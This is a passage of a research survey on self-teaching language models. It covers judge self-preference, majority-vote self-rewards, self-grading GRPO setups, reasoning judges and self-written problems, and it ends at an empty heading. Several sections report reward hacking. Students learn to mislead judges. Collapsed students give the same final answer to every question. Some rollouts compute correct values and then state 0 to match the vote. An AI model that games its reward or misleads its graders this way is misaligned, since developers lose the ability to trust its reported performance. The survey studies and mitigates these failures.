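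The table shows the scores for students based on Mistral-7B, with GPT and Gemini models as the judges.

| How the judge relates to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance cases, the model that wrote the data had learned from the judge's answers. The final student was two steps from the judge, but the effect was almost as strong as with direct training. In the "same series" case, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

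Leakage between GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero, at −0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for students based on Qwen2.5-14B. The score measures only how far the two judges disagree, so a low score doesn't prove that they were fair. If both rate the same style too highly, the score won't detect that shared bias.

The judges favoured their own students even though they couldn't reliably recognize the students' answers. When asked whether an answer came from their own student, they were right 41% to 53% of the time. However, a small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was 82.4% accurate, so the source of the training data left traces in the students' answers.

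The training method also made a large difference. Fine-tuning on the judge's text gave the score of 23.6%, while DPO on the judge's choices between answers gave only 5.2%, so in this experiment a teacher's text passed on more of its preferences than its grades did. A developer who trains a model on its own answers and then measures progress with the same model has the same-model kind of leakage, and may see an improvement that an outside judge would not.

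### When every answer comes from the student

All these studies compare answers from different models, but in on-policy training the student writes every answer in the group. If the same model is the grader, its score for rollout *i* can be written as

$$r_i = q_i + s + f_i$$

where $q_i$ is the quality of the answer, *s* is a bonus for the model's own work, and $f_i$ is a bonus for how familiar this particular answer looks. Every rollout receives the same *s*, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The familiarity bonus differs between rollouts and remains.

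Suppose four answers each deserve a 6, but the grader adds 0.5 to two of them for a familiar style. The scores are then 6.5, 6.5, 6 and 6. GRPO subtracts their mean (6.25) and divides by their standard deviation (0.25), which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The student learns to write in the familiar style, even though that style doesn't make the answers any better.

A bonus of 0.01 would give exactly the same advantages, because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. A small bias can therefore determine the whole update when the grader would otherwise give every answer the same grade. Random variation in the grades or real differences in quality would weaken this effect. If one answer deserves an 8, three deserve a 6, and one of those three gains 0.5 for its familiar style, the advantages are about +1.68, −0.15, −0.76 and −0.76. The best answer still gains the most, and the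 familiar one loses less than it should.

Mistakes that the grader shares with the student can do more damage. Suppose three rollouts contain an error that the grader also makes, so the grader gives each of them 8 and the one correct answer 5. The correct answer gets an advantage of −1.73 and the wrong ones get +0.58. Roytburg and colleagues are right to remove such cases when they measure self-preference, but the student still trains on them. Repeated updates of this kind can end in collapse if there is no outside check.

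The bonus *s* cancels only if the student wrote every answer in the group and the method compares those answers with each other. It still matters when a group mixes the student's rollouts with solutions by people or other models. It also matters when a pipeline keeps every answer above a fixed score, because the bonus can then lift weaker answers above that score.

This analysis follows from the GRPO formula, but no one has tested it directly. The evidence on likelihood comes from comparing model families, whose outputs differ much more in familiarity than two rollouts from one student do. Researchers could test the analysis by having both the grader and people rate a student's rollouts, then checking whether the grader overrates the ones to which it assigns the highest probability.

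### What reduces the bias?

The most direct remedy is to use a judge from another model family. In *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026), models take turns writing questions, answering them and judging the answers, but only models from other companies judge each answer. This rules out self-preference and family bias. Apartsin and Aperstein also found that the choice of judges matters more than their number, and that adding judges that often disagree with the rest can make a panel less reliable. For training, however, an outside judge means running a second model, which self-teaching is supposed to avoid.

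Hiding who wrote an answer takes less work. In the reading-comprehension experiment, replacing two words of a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to pick it when it was wrong. But when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to questions from the same dataset, two of the three judges did not favour their own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers. Such edits may have little self-preference to remove in judges like these.

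Rewriting whole answers has mixed results as well. Li and colleagues cut leakage between GPT and Gemini judges from 17.5% to 9.0% by removing distinctive style, and to 9.8% by removing distinctive formatting. On comparisons that people had labelled, they also measured how much more often GPT-4's errors favoured models that had learned from it than competing models. Paraphrasing increased this gap slightly, from 17.8 to 18.7 points. Reasoning before the verdict reduced it to 15.6, and calibrating the judge's scores on a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

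Another option is to break the verdict into parts. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% across four biased models. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the others improved much less.

Developers can also use human ratings to estimate a judge's bias and subtract it from the judge's scores, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest. This works for a leaderboard, but it would not change how a student's own rollouts compare within a group, because the same amount would come off every score. A correction for training would have to target familiarity, for example by adjusting each grade for the probability the grader assigns to the text. That could also lower the grade of an answer that deserves credit for being clear and predictable, so developers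 would first need human ratings of the student's rollouts to see how much of the grader's preference for familiar text is bias.

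## What happens when a model's own votes or grades become its reward?

A model can supply its own rewards by majority vote, without judging the quality of its answers. The model answers the same problem many times, the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label, and every rollout that matches it gets a reward of 1. The teacher is the student sampled many times, and its only advantage is that the majority answer is often more accurate than a single answer.

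### How a vote changes the odds

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the student picks the right one with probability 0.6. If five rollouts vote independently, the majority is right when at least three of them are:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k} \approx 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 \approx 0.68$$

If the student is right with probability 0.4, the same sum gives about 0.32. Voting amplifies whatever the student already tends to answer, including its errors.

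Repeating the vote and the training strengthens this effect. If the student learned in each round to answer exactly as the majority of its five votes did, its accuracy would rise from 0.6 to 0.68, 0.81, 0.95 and above 0.99 in four rounds. If it started at 0.4, its accuracy would fall to 0.32, 0.19, 0.05 and below 0.01.

The same thing happens with more than two answers. With enough votes, the pseudo-label is the student's most likely answer *m*. If the student has a separate logit for each answer, a small reward-based step changes the log-odds of *m* against any other answer *a* in proportion to

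$$p_m\,(1 - p_m + p_a)$$

where $p_m$ and $p_a$ are the two probabilities. This is always positive, so *m* stays the most likely answer and its probability tends to 1, whether or not it is right. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, describe this kind of reasoning, which takes each question separately, as the standard account of majority-vote rewards.

Votes on maths problems are safer than the two-answer example suggests, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If the student is right 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the right answer will win nearly every large vote. Errors are dangerous when many rollouts share them, because a wrong answer can then win the vote.

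### Early gains, then collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tested what they call self-rewarded training, which uses majority votes as the only reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems, with 32 rollouts for each problem, and tested it on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the AMC, an easier competition.

The student's accuracy peaked at about twice the original model's on each set it trained on. On 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, and on 919 older AIME problems, it essentially matched a model trained with the true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, it reached 75% of that model's final performance. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then deteriorated badly, while the model trained with true answers kept improving slowly. Training for more than two passes through MATH also ended in collapse.

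The reward provided no early warning of the collapse. At the moment accuracy fell, the reward jumped and the student's predictions moved abruptly away from those of the original model. The collapsed student wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This behavior is optimal under the training objective because the reward measures only agreement among the student's answers, and giving the same answer every time guarantees agreement.

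The outcome was different when Shafayat and colleagues trained on a very small set, the 30 questions of AIME 2024 without their answers. The rollouts settled on one answer per question, and accuracy stayed high. Once all the rollouts for a question agree, that question provides no further training signal. The researchers suspect that training on a large set causes trouble because the student keeps earning rewards for agreement on new problems, until giving the same answer to every problem becomes easier to learn than the mathematics.

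A model trained on majority-vote rewards can learn to discard correct results that it is still able to work out. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with these rewards. After 846 steps, one rollout correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, and another correctly derived the maximum speed of a wheel as τ₀/*k*. Both then gave 0 as the final answer. They earned the full reward because every other rollout for the same question also ended in 0.

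Some models are much more prone to this than others. In the same experiments, majority voting brought lasting improvement only to a maths-specialized model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at maths while its reward rose. Rahman and colleagues then trained the base version of that Llama model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on solutions with written-out reasoning. The resulting model did learn from votes, but not when the reasoning was removed from the fine-tuning data. They attribute the difference to whether a model's reasoning supports its final answers before reinforcement learning begins. This is plausible because a model whose answers depend only loosely on its reasoning has to change less to start writing 0 every time.

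### Why wrong votes can still give useful updates

Training on votes can improve a student's answers to questions it usually gets wrong. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on votes and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which were in the training data. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps, the trained model's majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as new samples alone would change. The improvement must have come from training on other problems. The standard account, in which each question only reinforces its own most common answer, has trouble explaining these early gains.

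Their explanation is that each training step adds up the updates from a batch of 256 problems and applies the total to one set of weights. At typical batch sizes, a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the student's responses to that problem. In the first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the problems with a usable signal, but by a first-order estimate the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76.

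A wrong vote therefore matters mainly if it pushes in the same direction as other wrong votes. For *B* updates of length *s* whose average cosine similarity to each other is ρ, the length of the total is

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Big\| = s\sqrt{B\,\big(1+(B-1)\rho\big)}$$

Suppose the updates based on the true answers have an average similarity ρ of 0.02. The updates from a batch of 256 then add up to a length of about 39.5*s*. If 100 of the votes are wrong, and each adds an error of length *s* in an unrelated direction, the errors add up to a length of 10*s*, about a quarter of the useful signal. In a batch ten times as large with the same share of wrong votes, the errors would be 9% of the signal. But if the errors also had an average similarity of 0.02, they would be 44% of the signal in the smaller batch and still 40% in the larger one.

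Majority votes belong to the first group, according to the measurements. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the true-answer updates had an average similarity of 0.022 on problems where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The errors averaged 0.0004 and 0.0002, about as low as for a random reward. Across five models, the expected vote-based update pointed in the same direction as the true one, within measurement accuracy.

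Wilson and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the true rewards. Flipping 20% of them at random left the update's expected direction unchanged. Flipping 20% by a fixed rule, which marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct, reduced the update's cosine similarity with the true direction to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31%, the update pointed slightly away from the true direction.

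Full training runs partly support this. Rahman and colleagues replaced the true answers to some problems with the model's own most common wrong answer. Their Qwen models kept most of their gains on maths and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced. Llama, and Qwen on graph puzzles, did worse once half the answers were wrong. So a student can learn a lot from mostly wrong labels, but only if it already has some grounding in the subject.

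Votes still work less well than true answers as a reward. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-vote majority on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote-based training and to 84.5% with true answers. The errors of successive steps also had a small similarity (0.03), so they accumulated slightly faster than they would have by chance.

The experiment also covers only the early phase of training, with runs of 26 steps. The vote-trained student's predictions became sharply more uncertain after step 15. The researchers did not analyse this change, which may have been the start of a collapse like the one in self-rewarded training, where the student ended up writing near-random text. The batch account would also explain why the collapse is so sudden. When a student starts to answer 0 to many different questions, the wrong votes all reward the same behaviour and no longer cancel.

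### Ways to delay or prevent the collapse

The simplest protection is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO problems, with their true answers, to monitor accuracy. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so this small sample was enough to find a good stopping point. They could also train for longer on easier problems. With only the easiest third of DAPO, the student kept improving over three passes and did about as well as when trained with true answers on the whole set. Easier problems can be selected without true answers by using the share of rollouts that give the majority answer as a measure of difficulty.

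A third option is a frozen labeller. The original model votes once on every problem before training starts, and the results are stored as labels. The student can't influence these labels, so answering 0 to everything no longer earns a high reward. In self-rewarded training, stored labels kept the run stable, and the student performed about as well as it did at its peak with fresh votes.

Frozen labels go out of date, though. At step 20 of their run, Wilson and colleagues found that the frozen model's majority vote was right on 33% of the problems and the current student's on 35%. But the frozen labels produced only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for current ones. Choosing between them means trading speed of learning against the risk of collapse.

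Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try a compromise in *Co-rewarding*. In their first version, another model rewords each question. The student answers both wordings, and the majority answer to each becomes the pseudo-label for the other. The second version takes the votes from a teacher that, like the one in SDPO, is updated slowly, keeping between 99% and 99.99% of its old weights at each update. The third combines the two. The table shows accuracy in percent after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

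| Source of the reward | Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B-Base, GSM8K | Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B-Base, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.2 | 26.2 | 72.4 | 27.8 |
| True answers | 83.6 | 85.1 | 86.6 | 87.2 |
| Student's own votes | 73.4 | 64.1 | 78.6 | 91.7 |
| Votes on the rephrased question | 73.8 | 75.9 | 78.4 | 88.0 |
| Votes of the slow teacher | 77.8 | 91.9 | 80.6 | 94.0 |
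| Both | 79.2 | 90.5 | 81.6 | 92.3 |

The slow teacher helped more than rephrasing. With rephrasing alone, training stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO, probably because a student that answers 0 to every question also answers 0 to every rewording. A teacher that never changed did worse than the slow one in most of the tests, which fits the problem with stale labels described above.

On GSM8K, the slow teacher's students beat those trained on the true answers. This result is less impressive because both models probably already knew the mathematics and failed on something like the format of the answer. They started below 30% on these grade-school problems while solving over 70% of the much harder MATH-500. On MATH-500, the students trained on true answers scored 4 to 5 points higher than the slow teacher's. The stability also takes extra computation, since rephrasing needed a larger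 model, Qwen3-32B, and the slow teacher has to write eight rollouts of its own for every problem.

These experiments also suggest that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct can improve when its own votes are the reward. Training on MATH with plain voting raised its MATH-500 score from 39.2% to 46.8%, almost as much as training with true answers did. When the training problems came from DAPO, voting brought the score to only 42.8%, compared with 49.4% for true answers, so the difficulty of the training problems may explain part of the disagreement with Rahman and colleagues.

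Another approach is to reward the reasoning as well as the final answer. In one rollout that Zhang and colleagues print, a student trained on plain votes correctly computes 109 + 33 = 142 and then states that the value is 0. *CoVo*, the method that Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) propose in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, would give such a rollout less reward. After each reasoning step, it measures which of the sampled final answers is most likely under the model, and it gives more reward when the rollout's own answer becomes the most likely early and stays so. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 51.2% with CoVo, compared with 51.8% for GRPO with true answers. However, CoVo needs at least two different sampled answers to compare, so it can't make this distinction if every rollout already ends in 0.

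### Merging rollouts into one reference answer

Voting can only select an answer that already appears in the rollouts, and it only works when a program can check whether two answers match. *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) removes both limits. The student writes eight rollouts, then a frozen copy of the original model reads them all and reconciles them into a new answer, which becomes the reference.

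For a maths problem, a rollout earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference. For an open question, the frozen copy turns the reference into at least five yes-or-no criteria. For a question about mild high blood pressure, these might include suggesting changes in diet, recommending a doctor and not offering a definite diagnosis. A separate judge, GPT-4o, checks each rollout against the criteria, and the reward is the share that the rollout meets.

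Merging several rollouts improves accuracy more than simply making another attempt. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-4B, a merged answer written from only one rollout was right 80% of the time, compared with 79% for the rollout itself. With eight rollouts, merging reached 85% and majority voting 81%. The merged answer differed from the majority on about 5% of questions and was right on 86% of those. On about 1% of questions, it was right even though all eight rollouts were wrong. This can happen when two rollouts make different mistakes and the merged answer keeps the correct steps from each.

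Jayalath and colleagues trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The largest relative gains over the starting scores were 30% on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, and 33% on MATH-500. For MATH-500, the models trained on the same 500 questions later used to test them, though without the answers. On HealthBench, the trained models did better with one answer than the original model did by merging eight, using about a ninth of the compute.

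Students trained on the self-written criteria clearly outperformed those whose judge only decided whether a rollout matched the reference. On two of the three models, the students trained on self-written criteria did about as well as those trained on the physicians' criteria.

However, part of this teaching comes from another model. GPT-4o applied the criteria during training and also graded the final HealthBench test, so the students may have learned to write answers that GPT-4o in particular scores highly. The physicians' criteria limit this risk in the test by giving the judge specific points to check, but grading with a second judge from another model family would show how much of the gain remains. The gains also level off as the student improves, because its rollouts become more alike and leave fewer differences to reconcile.

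### One model as player and referee

On open-ended tasks, the student can also grade its own rollouts directly. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding language models did this in separate rounds. Their initial supervised fine-tuning included examples of grading, but the later rounds did not train grading directly. A follow-up, Meta-Rewarding, also had the model judge its own judgements. Two methods from 2026 use GRPO to train the model continuously as both student and grader, and they differ in what ties the grades to anything outside the model.

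Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, anchor the referee in existing rankings. Each training batch mixes three kinds of task. Maths and coding problems have a known answer or a test. Open-ended prompts have neither, so the model scores all eight of its own rollouts in one go, and those scores are the rewards. The third kind trains the referee. The model scores several answers that people or other models have already ranked, and its reward is Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree:

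$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Four answers make six pairs. If the model's scores swap two neighbouring answers and rank the rest correctly, five pairs agree and one doesn't, so the reward is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

With Qwen2.5-7B, this worked better than training against a separate reward model. The student scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 16.46% on AIME, compared with 12.08% on AIME for the baseline, a gap of little more than one question per exam. The grading result is more informative. On RewardBench, which tests how well a model picks the better of two answers, the combined model scored 85.15 and the dedicated reward model 83.55. Using the same weights for answering and grading therefore did not make the grading worse, at least while ranked examples kept correcting it. Lu and colleagues also found that the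 balance between the three kinds of data was essential.

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has no such anchor. Qwen3-8B writes four answers to a prompt and compares each pair four times, twice in each order. An answer's reward grows with its share of wins. To keep the student from winning by writing longer answers, the method counts only comparisons between answers of similar length and multiplies each win by the loser's length divided by the winner's. A 100-word answer that beats a 110-word one gets 1.1 for the win. If the longer answer wins, it gets 0.91.

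The judge earns reward for consistency. Each comparison gets +1 if the answer the judge picks also has the better overall record among the four answers, and −1 if that answer has the worse record. After a few dozen steps, the student's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 52.37% to 59.90%. Meta-Rewarding reached 54.73% and the original self-rewarding method 51.29%, though Ou and colleagues ran both without their usual initial supervised training, to keep outside information out of the comparison.

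Rewarding consistency rules out some bad judges. If a judge always preferred the first answer, every answer would have the same number of wins once the answers were also compared in reverse order, and the judge would earn no reward. But a judge that always preferred answers with bullet points would be consistent and earn the full reward, while the student learned to write bullet points. As in majority voting, the reward measures agreement, which is evidence of quality only while the model's judgements still depend on quality.

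In both methods, the judge's preference for certain kinds of answers still affects the rewards. URPO's ranked examples can correct this preference if the people or models behind the rankings don't share it. In SERL, only the length rules and the short run limit it. Self-rewarded training also seemed to work for hundreds of steps, so SERL still needs to be tested in a much longer run, with people rating the student's answers at regular intervals.

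## Does a grader that reasons longer give a better reward?

A grader can spend more effort checking an answer than the student spent writing it, which may make the grader harder to fool. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommended training a reward model on written reasoning as well as final scores, to reduce reward hacking on some tasks. Reward hacking means raising the reward without getting better at what the reward is supposed to measure.

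*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges in full training runs. Students trained with reasoning judges scored much higher than those trained with non-reasoning judges, but the scores were misleading.

### Students trained on two kinds of judge

The standard in this study was gpt-oss-120b at high effort, which scored answers from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues trained smaller Qwen3 judges to match its scores. Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give the score directly. Reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the standard judge's written reasoning. They then trained with GRPO, where the reward for predicting $\hat{s}$ when the standard judge had given *s* was

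$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

A judge that gives a 6 where the standard judge gave a 9 therefore still gets a reward of 0.89. This second stage mostly fixed broken formatting, which had affected 5% to 10% of the judges' outputs.

Three students (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct) then trained on the judges' grades for up to 1,200 steps. During training, the standard judge scored their answers to 1,000 new requests.

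Every student trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most earned the top grade of 9 from that judge, but their scores from the standard judge rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but even the 14B judge did not prevent it. Penalizing the student for moving away from its original predictions didn't help either.

When students were trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, their scores from the standard judge kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Scores still fell for students trained with the 1.7B reasoning judge, though less than with the non-reasoning judge of that size.

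Liu and colleagues varied the effort by training 8B judges on reasoning that the standard judge had written at low, medium or high effort. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge's effort | Average reasoning in tokens | Agreement with the standard judge | Students' scores from the standard judge |
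|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.88 | Worst reward hacking |
| Medium | 200 | 85.99 | Better, especially for Qwen2.5 |
| High | 982 | 89.34 | Highest on average |

The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of high effort. The low-effort judge trained on about 125,000 examples, and the medium- and high-effort judges on about 165,000. For low and medium effort, the researchers also kept only the examples where the standard judge gave the same score at that effort as at high effort, which were probably the easier ones.

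### Why agreement did not predict the outcome

A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with the standard judge could easily have chosen a bad one. The next table includes two more variants. One is a non-reasoning judge given marking criteria that the standard judge wrote for each request, and the other is a reasoning judge trained only with rewards, without copying the standard judge's reasoning.

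| Judge | Agreement | Students' scores from the standard judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, copied reasoning | 89.34 | Kept rising |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned through rewards alone | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, copied reasoning | 85.94 | Kept rising |

The agreement test used 738 examples, with answers from a range of models that had not been trained to score well with the judge. But reinforcement learning pushes a model toward answers that the judge overrates, so a rare mistake by the judge can matter more than its average error.

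Suppose a judge wrongly gives a 9 to one kind of poor answer, which the student writes once in 10,000 attempts. A set of 738 test answers has a 93% chance of containing none of this kind. But if the student generates 1,000 rollouts per training step, it will write about ten such answers within 100 steps. Each one that outscores the rest of its group gets a positive advantage, so the student writes more of them, and the judge can then reward those too.

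*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) suggests a better measure than a fixed test. It tracks how well the judge's verdicts on the student's current answers match the correct ones, and treats a drop in this agreement during training as reward hacking.

### Does more effort make the reward safer?

The best-scoring students in Liu and colleagues' study got their high scores with outputs that misled the standard judge and other AI judges, so those scores are not evidence of better answers. More reasoning effort brought the training judge closer to the standard judge but did not make the standard judge a reliable measure of quality.

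The judge that copied the standard judge's reasoning may also have picked up its weaknesses. That would explain why outputs that exploited those weaknesses scored well with both judges, and why reasoning learned through rewards alone did not have the same effect.

A high-effort judge can also make reward hacking harder to notice. With the non-reasoning judges, the standard judge's score fell, which revealed the problem. Both scores rose with the reasoning judges, and the researchers found the problem by reading the outputs. More effort can therefore prevent some of a quick grader's errors, but it doesn't make the reward safe to optimize without other checks.

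*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that judges that reason can train worse students than judges that don't. The experiments used Qwen3 models for creative writing. The reference judge was a 32B model trained on Reddit votes that gave verdicts without reasoning. Smaller judges learned to match it, and students then trained on the smaller judges' choices between pairs of stories.

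Thinking judges matched the reference more often at every size. Yet in seven of eight settings, the student trained with a judge that answered directly reached a higher peak. The average lead was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two thirds of comparisons. In a separate test, a 4B thinking judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better student than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

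The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues' thinking judges learned through rewards alone, and so did the reasoning judges whose students failed in Liu and colleagues' study. The reference judge answered directly, so it may also have favoured students of judges that did the same. When a different model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it preferred the stories by those students in only 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to be conclusive.

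### What the results mean for a model that grades itself

Liu and colleagues did not study self-teaching, and their judges and students were mostly different models. The closest match was a Qwen3-4B judge with a student from a later version of the same model. The judges had also learned to grade from a much larger model, which a model that teaches itself doesn't have. When the original Qwen3-4B served as a reasoning judge, it soon gave its students higher grades, but the standard judge's grades showed only limited improvement.

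In a comparison by Raychev and colleagues that comes closer to self-teaching, the original Qwen3-4B graded a student that started from Qwen3-4B and wrote with thinking off. The student peaked at 542 Elo points when the judge had thinking on and at 476 when it had thinking off. With that 66-point gap, the first student would win about 59% of comparisons against the second, but each peak comes from a single run. The same student peaked much higher with judges trained to match the reference, at 803 when the judge had thinking on and 961 when it had thinking off.

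### Checking one proof many times

Extra effort can also go into more checks instead of longer ones. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used this approach for mathematical proofs. They trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. A proof writer then started from the verifier's weights and trained on the verifier's scores. As the writer improved, a single check was more likely to miss its mistakes, so the verifier needed new training examples. The pipeline labelled these as follows:

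1. The verifier checks each new proof several times.
2. Whenever a check reports a fault, the model runs further checks on that report and decides by majority whether it is valid.
3. If enough of the reports with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no check finds a valid fault, the proof gets a 1. The pipeline discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling completely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

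If one check finds a particular flaw 10% of the time, eight independent checks will find it 57% of the time, and 64 will find it 99.9% of the time. But if each check also wrongly faults a sound proof 5% of the time, only about 4% of sound proofs will pass all 64 checks, which is why the pipeline also checks the reports.

Training on these labels teaches the verifier to find in one check what previously took many, much as a student learns from a teacher run at higher effort. But the process relied on experts at the start, who scored both the first proofs and the first fault reports.

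Shao and colleagues also found that when the writer produced a proof and assessed it in the same output, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore gave the proof's score a weight of 0.76 in the reward and an accurate, well-founded self-assessment a weight of 0.24.

A successor, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), uses a stricter rule. A trained verifier checks each proof eight times, and the pipeline accepts the proof only if all eight checks pass. This verifier clearly outperformed GPT-5.5 at very high effort on held-out proofs.

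More checks can't correct every mistake. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, had models rank 128 of their own answers to each problem, without any further training. If the model ranks a wrong answer at least as high as a right one with probability *p*, that error splits into two parts:

$$p = \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{p^2}_{\text{squared bias}}$$

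The variance comes from inconsistent judgements, and averaging over more checks reduces it. The remaining bias comes from errors that most checks share, so adding checks can't remove it. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that bias would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining error if the number of checks kept growing. Even with their best method, final accuracy was on average 14.3 points below the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 128.

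Higher effort may also add little when the grader has detailed instructions. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) graded proofs out of 7, with a separate marking scheme for each problem. They measured how far a grader's scores, relative to the average for each problem, differed from Gemini 3 Pro's. The average difference for gpt-oss-20b was 1.19 at medium effort and 1.17 at high effort, so they trained with medium effort, which takes less compute. However, this test also used a fixed set of answers, and Liu and colleagues' results show that small differences on such tests are a poor guide to training results.

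### What the grading costs

A reasoning grader can use as much computing power as the student. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train each student and another 32 to run its reasoning judge, for around 120 hours. At high effort, the judge wrote an average of 982 tokens about each answer, 23 times as many as at low effort. The students' answers could be at most 2,048 tokens long. Comparing answers in pairs took more computation, because eight answers form 28 pairs. Training this way took about six times as long as training with each answer scored separately.

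Repeated checking also takes a lot of computation. For its hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, or 4,096 checks before the first revision.

A fair comparison of graders has to count the compute they use. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) does this by including grading in a roughly fixed compute budget for training. If a high-effort grader uses as much compute as the rest of training, replacing it with one that uses very little frees enough compute for about twice as many rollouts. The high-effort grader should have to produce a better student than the low-effort grader does with those extra rollouts.

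### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the effort of both grader and student within one model. gpt-oss-20b would suit such a study because the same weights can run at low or high effort. The simplest design has four conditions, with the grader and the student each at low or high effort. The grader would be a frozen copy of the student's starting weights, as in *Grad2Reward* (2026), so that grading stays consistent during training. Further runs could update the grader along with the student.

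Let *Q*(*g*, *s*) be the quality of the trained student's answers, according to an outside judge, when the grader used effort *g* and the student used effort *s*. With *H* for high and *L* for low, the main quantity of interest is

$$I = \big[Q(H,L) - Q(L,L)\big] - \big[Q(H,H) - Q(L,H)\big]$$

The first bracket is how much a high-effort grader helps a student that writes quickly, and the second is how much it helps a student that reasons at length. A positive *I* would mean that grading effort helps more when the student uses less effort. If both brackets were positive and about equal, grading effort would help regardless of the student's effort. A fifth condition, in which a low-effort grader checks each answer many times using as many tokens in total as the high-effort grader, would show whether long reasoning is better than repeated checking.

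The outside judge should come from a different model family. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to score students trained on another model's grades. People should also rate a sample of the outputs, since outputs can mislead several AI judges at once. Some tasks should have known answers that the grader never sees.

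A student's reasoning effort may change during training, even if the setting doesn't. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the improvement from training with thinking off to thinking behaviour that spreads into that mode. Researchers should therefore test each student at both effort settings and at equal token limits. They should also use several seeds per condition and train for well over 1,000 steps, because the sharp rise in Liu and colleagues' scores began only after 700 to 1,000 steps.

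## What happens when the model also writes its own problems?

Most of the training so far used problems that people or other models had written, and a student can outgrow a fixed set. A model that writes its own problems can keep adjusting them to its current ability. The teacher then acts as a problem writer, which papers call a proposer, challenger or conjecturer, and they call the student a solver. Both start from the same model, and a typical round has five steps:

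1. The writer produces new problems, often after seeing some earlier ones.
2. A check removes invalid problems, such as programs that crash.
3. The student attempts each remaining problem several times.
4. The writer earns a reward that depends on how often the student succeeds.
5. The student trains on the problems, usually with GRPO or a similar method.

### How hard should a problem be?

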